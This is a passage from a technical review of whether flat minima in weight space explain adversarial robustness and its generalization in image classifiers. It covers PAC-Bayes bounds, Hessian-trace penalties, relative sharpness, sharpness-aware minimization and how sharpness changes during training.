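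With the misprinted $1/(2\alpha)$, the complexity term would be about 10, which is still uninformative. The misprint is more misleading if a reader takes $\alpha$ itself to be 0.005, because the printed formula then gives 0.19, which looks useful, while the correct one gives 2.5. At that $\alpha$, the noise vector is also about 17 times as long as the weight vector.

A better prior helps, but not enough. The prior above has the same narrow spread as the noise, so the trained weights lie very far out in its tail. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) instead chooses the prior's spread from a preset grid to suit the weights. In the notation used here, the divergence is then at most

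$$\tfrac12\Big[1+N\ln\Big(1+\frac{1}{r^2}\Big)\Big].$$

The table gives the complexity term for both priors, leaving out the small extra cost of the grid.

| Length of noise relative to weights, $r$ | Prior with the same spread as the noise | Prior with spread chosen from a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,400 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 53 |
| 1 | 42 | 35 |
| 42 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With either prior, the noise has to be about 42 times as long as the weight vector before the complexity term falls to 1. Neyshabur and colleagues also state a tighter version of the theorem that helps when the noisy network's training error is small, but even if that error were zero, the noise would have to be about 15 times as long as the weight vector. Noise that large would destroy what the network had learned, so the flatness term would grow before the complexity term became small.

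### The Trace of Hessian bound

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, a paper published at the CVPR conference in 2023, criticized AWP as only loosely connected to its bound. They wanted a training objective that follows from the bound itself. The square root makes this difficult, so they started from a linear form. With $\rho$ the adversarial loss on the training set and $L$ the expected adversarial loss on new images, it reads

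$$\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+u)]\le \mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+C.$$

The number $\beta$ is usually proportional to the size of the training set, and $C$ does not depend on the weights or the noise. The prior is again a Gaussian centred at zero, with variance $\sigma_0^2$, but each weight $w_j$ now has its own noise variance $\sigma_j^2$.

The Hessian enters when they expand the loss around the trained weights. The noise averages to zero, so the slope drops out and the curvature remains:

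$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]\approx\rho(w)+\tfrac12\sum_j\sigma_j^2h_j,\qquad h_j=\frac{\partial^2\rho}{\partial w_j^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues then choose the noise that makes the bound smallest. More noise in $w_j$ costs more where the loss curves steeply, but less noise increases the divergence from the prior. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_j^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1+\beta\sigma_0^2h_j}.$$

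A weight with high curvature therefore gets little noise. With these variances inserted, the curvature contributes

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_j\ln\big(1+\beta\sigma_0^2h_j\big)\approx\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\sum_jh_j=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

and the weights that minimize the bound are those that minimize

$$\rho(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

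The objective thus combines the adversarial loss with penalties on large weights and curvature. Replacing $\ln(1+x)$ with $x$ keeps the bound valid, because $\ln(1+x)$ never exceeds $x$ and the step can only loosen the bound. The expansion is harder to justify because it omits higher-order terms. Wang and colleagues treat these terms as small because $\sigma_0$ is small, but they are sums over all the weights and can add up in a large network.

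#### From the bound to a training method

Computing the trace for a whole network at every training step is too expensive, and Wang and colleagues found a cheaper random estimate too noisy for training. They therefore penalize only the trace for the last layer, which has an exact formula. Let $z$ be the features that enter the last layer for an attacked image, and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The image contributes

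$$\|z\|^2\sum_kp_k(1-p_k).$$

The method adds the average of this quantity, multiplied by a tuned constant $\lambda$, to the training loss. The paper tests whether the penalty also affects the other layers by training a three-layer network on 500 points from a toy two-class problem. After about epoch 60, penalizing the last layer reduced the trace of the whole network nearly as much as penalizing every layer. The paper also proves that, in ReLU networks, a curvature quantity in each layer is at most the corresponding quantity in the next layer multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights between them.

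The formula contains no label, so its value is the same whether a prediction is right or wrong. The sum over $k$ is 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely, but about 0.02 when one class gets 99% of the probability and the others share the rest. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shortening the features or by making predictions more confident, including wrong predictions. The trace has the same weakness as the flatness measures that depend on confidence.

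#### Results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Vision Transformers, image networks that use attention instead of convolution. All the networks were pretrained on a larger image collection, and the CIFAR runs also used a million synthetic images. The comparison included AWP, stochastic weight averaging (SWA, which uses a running average of the weights) and S2O (which penalizes statistical correlations between weights). The table gives robust accuracy in percent under two attacks from AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ViT-L16 is the larger of the two architectures shown.

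| Training method | CIFAR-10, ViT-L16 | CIFAR-100, ViT-L16 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 | ImageNet, ViT-L16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.8 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| with SWA | 61.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| with S2O | 60.2 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| with AWP | 62.4 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| with trace penalty | 61.7 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 48.8 |

On ImageNet, the penalty raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points for the smaller network and 4.7 points for the larger one. With TRADES as the base method, the larger network gained 8.0 points, from 40.9% to 48.9%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 77.8% to 70.1%. The method used almost no extra memory or time.

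The CIFAR results are much less clear. Wang and colleagues regard differences below one point on CIFAR as insignificant. The penalty lowered CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from 61.7% to 61.0% on a hybrid architecture with plain adversarial training. Their standard errors account only for the number of test images, not for variation between training runs.

These results include robust accuracy on test images but not on training images, so they do not show whether the gap between the two narrowed. The gains also do not validate the bound, because the method penalizes only one layer, tunes $\lambda$ by experiment and never computes the bound's value.

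### Bounds that give informative numbers

Dziugaite and Roy showed in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) that PAC-Bayes bounds can give upper limits on error below 100% in the non-adversarial setting. They optimized the bound itself, searching for a noisy network that performs well and has low complexity, rather than computing the bound for a network already trained in the usual way.

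*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) gives the first informative generalization bounds for error under attack. Its networks have noisy weights and also use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and predicts the most frequent class. Smoothing gives a provable distance within which no attack can change that prediction. It therefore puts an upper limit on robust training error, which PGD cannot do.

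They computed informative bounds for a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. The bounds were only slightly above the certified error on held-out images. The CIFAR-10 result needed a prior learned from data, because with a prior fixed in advance the trained network did no better than random guessing. Learning the prior moves its centre towards good weights, which reduces the distance that made the complexity term so large in the calculation above.

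The result covers attacks limited by L2 (straight-line) distance, not the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, and applies to noisy, smoothed networks rather than the standard networks in most studies of flatness. Its bound has no separate flatness term because its training error is already that of the noisy network. Mustafa and colleagues point out that the methods of Wu and Wang, though successful in experiments, give no guarantee about robust error on new data.

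Other bounds for standard networks have not closed this gap. Xiao, Sun and Luo's *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) uses the norms of the weight matrices to give a tighter robust bound than earlier work. Mustafa and colleagues still consider it uninformative for modern networks.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, follow a bound through the course of adversarial training. Its flatness term is $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much the weights fluctuate because each update uses only a small batch of images. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$, their formula for a settled training process gives

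$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta\,\gamma_i}{(1-\kappa)\big(2-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\big)},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in that direction, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\gamma_i$ the variance of the gradient noise and $\kappa$ the momentum setting. While $\eta\lambda_i$ is small, curvature almost cancels out, because a sharper direction also has smaller fluctuations. The term then depends mainly on the learning rate and the gradient noise, so a sharper minimum need not have a larger flatness term.

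Xu and Zhang estimate only the leading directions and leave out the training loss and the constants, so their calculation can show how parts of the bound change over time but does not give a limit on the error. In the current version, which cites work from 2026, they describe existing robust bounds as often loose and dependent on strong assumptions.

Another line of theory uses stability, a limit on the loss's sensitivity to the training data, instead of flatness, a limit on its sensitivity to the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any test example by at most a fixed amount. The expected generalization gap is then at most that amount.

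*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2024) proves a stability bound for sufficiently wide two-layer networks and finds that early stopping can control it. Hosseini et al.'s (2025) bound for convex losses has numerical support only from logistic regression. Neither Hosseini et al.'s bound nor Xu and Zhang's updated analysis gives an informative limit on the error of a standard deep network trained adversarially.

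### Why a bound does not rank models

A PAC-Bayes bound guarantees that the noisy version of a network will have low robust error on new images if the network has low robust training error, a small complexity term and a flat loss, meaning that weight noise raises the loss little. The bound does not imply that a sharp network will generalize badly. If it limits network A's error to 30% and network B's to 60%, B could still have the lower true error, for example 10% against A's 25%.

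Comparing networks by flatness alone is weaker still, because the other terms in the bound can differ between them. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for ordinary training and concludes that flatter minima generalize better. It absorbs the squared distance between the initial and trained weights into a constant because this distance does not depend on the noise. But the distance can differ between networks, so a flat minimum far from the initial weights can have a worse bound than a sharper one nearby. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) also needs a second term, which measures how well the training sample represents the data.

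Some bounds cover every minimum below a given sharpness instead of comparing individual networks. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, for a class of theoretical learning problems, any such bound becomes uninformative once the permitted Hessian trace is too large.

Experiments with ordinary training also show that flatness alone does not reliably predict generalization. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. Among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, even though networks that memorize random labels cannot generalize. Sharpness and the norm of the weights together separated the two groups correctly.

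Even measures that combine sharpness with the norm of the weights rank models by generalization only moderately well. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites results from Jiang and colleagues' study of more than 10,000 ordinarily trained models. The combined measures had rank correlations with generalization of 0.360 for average-case sharpness and 0.398 for worst-case sharpness, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

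## Whether flat weights give robustness to changed inputs

The bounds above concern how much robustness carries over from training images to new ones. A more basic question is whether flatness in weight space makes a network resist changed images at all. Here the flatness is that of the ordinary loss, on unattacked images, and the network need not have trained on adversarial examples. A network can have a small robust generalization gap without being robust. An ordinarily trained network typically has almost no gap at the 8/255 limit, because its robust accuracy is near 0% on both training and test images.

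### How one layer turns an input change into a weight change

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the output changes by $W\delta$. Leaving $x$ alone and adding the following matrix to the weights has the same effect:

$$V=\frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad (W+V)x=Wx+W\delta\,\frac{x^{\top}x}{\|x\|^2}=W(x+\delta).$$

For example, weights $(3,1)$ and input $(1,2)$ give an output of 5. Changing the input to $(1.1,2)$ raises the output to 5.3, and so does changing the weights to $(3.06,1.12)$. The weight change is never larger, in relative terms, than the input change:

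$$\frac{\|V\|}{\|W\|}\le\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

If the loss on $x$ barely rises under any weight change of up to 1%, it also barely rises under any 1% change to the layer's input.

The difficulty is that $V$ depends on $x$. Flatness usually describes the average loss over many images, but an attacker chooses a separate $\delta$ for each image, and each $\delta$ corresponds to a different $V$. A weight change that raises the loss on one of 50,000 images by 5 and does not affect the others raises the average by only 0.0001. The average loss can therefore look flat even if every image has an adversarial version nearby.

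In a deep network, only the first layer receives the image itself. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this layer to connect the two kinds of sensitivity. Let $f$ be an output of the network, $W_1$ the first layer's weights, and $g$ the derivative of $f$ with respect to $W_1x$. Then

$$\nabla_x f=W_1^{\top}g,\qquad \nabla_{W_1}f=g\,x^{\top},\qquad \|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|.$$

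If the factor $\|W_1\|/\|x\|$ is moderate, an output that changes little with the first layer's weights also changes little with the image. Ma and Ying found a high correlation between sharpness and sensitivity to the input. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) notes that the bound does not explain this correlation, because the factor varies so much that the correlation can be positive or negative in different experiments. The bound also covers only the slope at the training images, so it does not limit how much the output can change a finite distance away from them.

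### Relative flatness and a local guarantee

Petzka and colleagues applied the same equivalence to a later layer. They split a network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of $m$ numbers, and a weight matrix $w$ that acts on those features. For any matrix $A$,

$$w\big(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)\big)=(w+wA)\,\phi(x),$$

so a change to the features has the same effect as a change to $w$. Their relative flatness combines the curvature with the size of the weights:

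$$\kappa_{\text{exact}}=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of the matrix, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, used a simpler upper bound on this quantity for the network's last weight matrix. They call it relative sharpness, because higher values mean a sharper loss. For one image and cross-entropy loss, it is the last-layer trace that Wang and colleagues penalize, multiplied by the squared size of the weights:

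$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_jp_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. Their argument from this quantity to robustness has four steps:

1. Moving the image by a distance of at most $\delta$ moves its features by at most $L\delta$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which the feature extractor can magnify a change.
2. If the feature vector has length at least $r$, its movement equals $\Delta A\phi(x)$ for some rotation or reflection $A$ and some $\Delta\le L\delta/r$.
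3. By the identity above, this has the same effect as adding $\Delta wA$ to the weights.
4. Expanding the loss around $w$ limits its rise to

$$\Delta\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w\ell\|+\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\kappa+\text{remainder}.$$

Walter and colleagues then set the slope term to zero, on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. For a network with $k$ classes, this gives

$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)\le\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3kmL^6}{24r^3}.$$

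A flatter last layer lowers the first term. Setting the right side equal to a tolerated rise $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\delta$ gives a radius within which the loss should rise by less than $\varepsilon$. When the first term dominates, the radius is about $(r/L)\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\kappa}$. Walter and colleagues report a cube root, but they divide the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient in their appendix.

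Flatness can enlarge the radius only so far. Even with $\kappa=0$, the second term limits it to

$$\frac{r}{L^2}\Big(\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{km}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

With 10 classes, 512 features, $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.078 if $L=1$ and 0.0008 if $L=10$. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as tight, but the calculation shows how strongly the guarantee depends on the feature extractor, which can magnify small image changes no matter how flat the last layer is.

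Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Relative sharpness describes the loss at one image. Further from that image, the network's features and probabilities can be completely different, and the sharpness measured at the image does not constrain them.

### The missing slope term

Opazo (2026) found in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this local guarantee is invalid as stated. Training minimizes the average loss, so at a minimum the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero, but each gradient need not be zero. With cross-entropy, finite weights and nonzero features, no example's gradient is ever zero, because making the correct class more probable always lowers the loss further.

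Opazo's counterexample has one feature, two classes and three training examples, all at $x=1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving $x$ from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232. The published bound allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual rise. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.030, but this change of 0.01 raises the loss by more than that.

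The slope term also matters in trained networks. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo moved the features of each of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The table compares the slope term with the curvature term (the one containing $\kappa$).

| Feature change relative to feature length | Cases where the loss rose more than the curvature term | Slope term divided by curvature term (median) |
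|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 |

Curvature matters least for the smallest changes, where a local guarantee should be most reliable. The comparison omits the published bound's cubic term and changes the features directly, so it does not measure how often the full bound fails for attacked images.

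Opazo's replacement keeps the slope. For any change $d$ to the features $h$,

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\le\|d\|\,\|\nabla_h\ell\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample this bound exceeds the true rise by only 0.03%. On the trained networks it held in every case, with a median of 1.04 times the true rise at the smallest feature change and 38 times at the largest. Dividing the resulting feature radius by $L$ turns it into a radius for images, if a valid $L$ is known.

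The repaired bound no longer includes the measured curvature $\kappa$. The radius depends on the slope of the loss and the distances between class weights, so a low $\kappa$ alone does not guarantee robustness to changed inputs.

A second problem is that adding the same vector to every class's weights can make $\|w\|^2$, and therefore $\kappa$, arbitrarily large without changing any probability, because it shifts all the logits equally. This addition does not change the exact relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues. Opazo corrects the simpler version by first subtracting the average class vector from each class's weights. In five ordinarily trained ResNets, the uncorrected value started only 10 to 12% above the corrected one and moved closer to it during training. However, the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the value on average.

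This ambiguity matters more when researchers use $\kappa$ to guide training, as Han and colleagues did in 2025 to test whether flatness causes ordinary generalization. Opazo made pairs of networks that had identical predictions but whose $\kappa$ differed by a factor of 100, then gave both networks a single training update that included $\kappa$ in the objective. After the update, in all five pairs of fully trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, the two networks differed by at least 0.99 in some predicted probability. When the update used the corrected measure instead, their predictions still matched to within rounding error.

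In longer CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained with the uncorrected term were on average 10.6 points less accurate than those trained without it. They gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and made scheduled changes to the optimizer. Such a term can clearly suppress generalization, but part of its effect may come from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Opazo concludes that the runs do not establish whether flatness is necessary for generalization.

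The first objection does not apply to the ICLR paper's inequality when the slope term is kept, or to its experiments, which do not rely on the certificate. The second objection matters little for comparisons within one network, where $w$ stays fixed.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Like the trace penalty, $\kappa$ does not depend on which class is correct. With two classes, the sum $\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.02 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, 0.5 at the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely, and 0.02 again when the model gives the wrong class 99%. An attack that pushes an image well past the boundary should therefore move it through a sharp region and into a flat one.

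Walter and colleagues observed this in four architectures trained without adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran ten steps of PGD at the 8/255 limit and computed relative sharpness for the image at every step. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that sharpness on CIFAR-10 began to fall around the third step and approached zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. On CIFAR-100 the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in flat ones. Walter and colleagues call these flat regions, where the network is confidently wrong, the "Uncanny Valley". They found the same rise and fall in sharpness in four earlier layers of a wide residual network.

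They also changed flatness without retraining, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor $s$. This changes only the network's confidence, so the same images fool it before and after, even though a larger $s$ makes the loss flatter around correctly classified images.

Under a very weak attack, limited to an L2 distance of 0.025, the unscaled ResNet-18 kept 90.33% accuracy. As $s$ grew, the loss rose less along the attack's path. At $s=50$ it stayed almost constant at first, then rose sharply. Images with lower initial sharpness generally had wider flat basins around them, though this relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. The basins were too narrow to stop an attack of ordinary size from changing the prediction.

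The standard 8/255 attack gave a much more misleading result. Measured robust accuracy rose from 0% at $s=1$ to 93% at $s=100$, which equals the network's accuracy on clean images, and it closely followed relative sharpness. But the scaled networks were no more robust, since adversarial examples made for the unscaled network fooled all of them. Their extreme confidence had made the gradients too small for PGD to find the adversarial examples. A study that used only this attack would wrongly report a strong link between flatness and robustness.

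Walter and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an L2 attack of size 0.5, 20 times the size of the weak attack, and found flat basins about 20 times as wide. The network's Hessian trace was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so it was slightly sharper despite being far more robust. They attribute this to its lower confidence.

Adversarially trained networks also have flat regions where they are confidently wrong, but these regions are further from the original inputs. In the 2024 experiments, attacks at 12/255 on wide residual networks trained at limits of 6/255 or more stayed in sharp regions. A longer attack at 24/255 reached flat regions.

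### Sharpness-aware minimization without adversarial examples

If flat weights do give some robustness, training for flatness on clean images should produce it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method of this kind. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, compared its objective with that of adversarial training:

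$$\min_w\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v;x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_w\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y).$$

They call the two methods dual because one perturbs the weights and the other perturbs the input. In a linear layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, perturbing the weights by $V$ changes the output by $Vx$, and perturbing the input by $\delta$ changes it by $W\delta$. Later layers that tolerate one kind of change may therefore also tolerate the other.

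Zhang and colleagues made the argument precise for a linear classifier. One input feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability $p$, and a small attack cannot change its sign. Another $n$ features are noisy and have means of only $\eta$ times the label, so an attack can easily reverse what they indicate. Robustness depends on the weight of the reliable feature divided by the total weight of the others. Under ordinary training this ratio is

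$$R=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with an attack of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the ratio $R$ by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$ when $\rho$ is small. Both methods shift weight to the reliable feature, but SAM's effect is much weaker. With $\eta=0.1$, an attack of size 0.01 raises $R$ by 11%, and SAM needs a weight perturbation $\rho$ of about 0.41 to do the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation does not carry over directly to deep networks.

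Their experiments agree with it on the direction of the effect. The table gives accuracy in percent for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The baseline is standard training on clean images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, L-infinity 1/255 | AutoAttack, L2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
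| Adversarial training, L-infinity 8/255 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial training, L2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

SAM with $\rho=0.4$ scored 20 points higher than SGD against AutoAttack without losing clean accuracy, but it remained 28 to 33 points behind adversarial training. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation here than in the scaling experiment.

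The attacks are also small. The L-infinity limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual 8/255, and the L2 limit is a quarter of the one used in adversarial training. These results therefore do not show that SAM alone gives useful robustness at the standard limit.

On CIFAR-100, SAM raised accuracy under the same L2 AutoAttack from 11.4% with SGD to 25.4%. The paper's opening comparison makes the gain look larger because it starts from 3.4%, the result for the optimizer Adam. Even very mild adversarial training, with an L2 limit of only 16/255, was far more robust than SAM. It reached 57.9% under attack and 74.3% on clean images, compared with 30.1% and 77.8% for SAM's best setting. Its accuracy was therefore almost 28 points higher under attack and 3.5 points lower on clean images.

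For SAM with $\rho=0.3$ on CIFAR-10, one of the paper's tables gives an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.8% and another gives 57.8%, so small differences between SAM settings are hard to trust. The advantage of adversarial training is much larger and holds whichever figure is correct.

### From robust inputs back to flat weights

The equivalence can also run in the other direction, from inputs to weights. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, used it to explain data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. They consider augmentations that can produce every image within a small distance $\gamma$ of the original. If the network has a low loss on all these images, they argue, it also has a low loss for all weight changes up to a size of about

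$$\gamma\,\min_x\frac{\sigma_{\min}^{x}}{\sigma_{\max}^{w}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}^{x}$ is the smallest ratio of output change to input change when the input changes slightly, and $\sigma_{\max}^{w}$ is the largest ratio of output change to weight change when the weights change slightly. This direction avoids the averaging problem, since a loss that is low on every image is also low on average. Yoo and Yoon limit the theory to augmentations that keep an image's label.

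One study trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five augmentation methods. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima than training without them on all three flatness measures. These methods sometimes produce images very close to the original. DeepAugment and StyleAugment, which almost never produce such images on CIFAR, gave mixed results.

Greater flatness brought little resistance to attacks. On CIFAR-10, the error under an L2 attack fell from 77.7% to 70.7% with AugMix, 76.3% with RandAugment and 65.2% with PixMix. Under an L-infinity attack, it rose from 98.5% to more than 99% with all three. On Tiny ImageNet, the three methods also gave flatter minima but raised the L2 error by 1 to 6 percentage points. Yoo and Yoon see the results as support for their theory because the methods helped more consistently with other kinds of change, such as blur and noise.

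The link between robustness to changed inputs and robustness to changed weights also depends on the network's size. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) compared three networks of different sizes that had the same decision boundary, and so the same robustness to changed inputs. The larger networks were more robust to adversarial changes to their weights.

A model that resists changed inputs can even have a sharper loss. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) studies a linear classifier with weights $w$. An L2 attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers the classifier's margin on every example by $\epsilon\|w\|$. Because $\|w\|$ is a curved function, the attack adds curvature proportional to $\epsilon/\|w\|$ to the adversarial loss in every direction except that of $w$. The paper's theorem, that training against larger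 attacks gives a sharper minimum, assumes that the loss is at a minimum for each example separately. With finite weights, this holds only if the attack cancels the whole input, so the theorem has little bearing on realistic training. The added curvature does not depend on that assumption. Two models trained against attacks of different sizes can therefore differ in the flatness of their adversarial loss for a reason unrelated to how well their robustness generalizes to new examples.

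## Observation: how sharpness changes during a training run

If sharp minima cause poor robust generalization, the adversarial loss should stay flat in weight space while a network still generalizes well and become sharper once robust overfitting begins. Following one network through training is a simple way to check this, because the architecture, data and training method stay the same. Two studies of ordinary mini-batch training found this pattern, but a 2026 study of full-batch training found that sharpness rises and then tends to fall.

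### The landscape before and after the best checkpoint

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues tracked the PreAct ResNet-18 that ended with a 41-point gap over 200 epochs of training. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut. Every 20 epochs, they plotted the adversarial loss on training images along a random direction in weight space. The curves were very flat before the peak, while the gap was small, and grew steeper after it as the gap widened. Two-dimensional plots at epochs 100, 140 and 200 showed the same pattern.

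They saw the same pattern with two other architectures (VGG-19 and WideResNet-34-10), two other datasets (CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers), attacks limited by L2 distance, and two other learning-rate schedules. The timing varied widely:

- On SVHN, robust test accuracy peaked around epoch 10, and the landscape began to sharpen then.
- With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly from 0.1 to 0, the gap widened and the landscape sharpened after about epoch 120.
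- With a cyclic schedule, which raises the rate to 0.2 by epoch 80 and then lowers it to 0, both changes came after about epoch 175.

Sharpening therefore accompanied the widening gap and did not begin after a fixed number of epochs. It may still depend on the learning rate. The schedules' formulas give a rate of about 0.035 at epoch 120 of the cosine run and 0.042 at epoch 175 of the cyclic run. (The paper lists 0.34 and 0.16, which do not fit its schedules.) SVHN is the exception, since its landscape began to sharpen about 90 epochs before the first learning-rate cut.

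These plots also show that the landscape was already flat long before epoch 103, when the network was less robust than at that epoch. Measuring flatness therefore could not have identified epoch 103 as the best checkpoint, though it could have shown that training had gone on too long.

### The same pattern in numbers

Stutz and colleagues measured how sharpness changes during training, which Wu and colleagues had judged by eye. They trained a ResNet-18 for 150 epochs in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.05 that they cut tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. The best checkpoint was at epoch 60. After that, the adversarial loss on test images rose, as did average-case flatness, worst-case flatness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, all of which are higher when the loss is sharper. Their epoch-by-epoch plots showed a clear correlation between test loss and each flatness measure.

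Test loss rose from 1.53 at the early-stopped checkpoint to 3.91 at the end, when the loss on training images was only 0.17. Robust error under AutoAttack rose from 54.6% to 62.8%.

The eigenvalue followed robust overfitting even though Stutz and colleagues computed it from the loss on clean images. Worst-case flatness of the clean loss also rose during overfitting, but its average-case flatness did not follow overfitting well. Some measures can therefore track robust overfitting within one run without using adversarial examples.

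For early stopping, Stutz and colleagues chose the checkpoint by testing robustness on 500 held-out images every five epochs, without looking at flatness. In every network whose robustness improved with early stopping, the chosen checkpoint was also flatter than the final one. They conclude that early stopping improves robustness by finding flatter minima along the training path. The measurements support the claim that early stopping finds flatter points, although "minima" is a loose term for checkpoints at which the training loss is still falling. The measurements do not test whether this flatness causes the improvement in robustness.

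In another of their runs, which used label smoothing, the loss became much less sharp during training, but test loss still rose from 1.46 to 2.12. Robust error rose by 7.2 points, from 54.0% to 61.2%, compared with 8.2 points for the baseline. A network can therefore overfit almost as badly with much less sharpening.

### Learning-rate cuts as a rival explanation

Sharpness can also rise simply because the learning rate falls. Consider gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a one-dimensional valley of curvature $a$ with its minimum at $w^*$. Each step changes the distance to the minimum by a fixed factor:

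$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(1-\eta a)(w_t-w^*).$$

If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A step size of 0.01 is therefore stable only in valleys with a curvature below 200.

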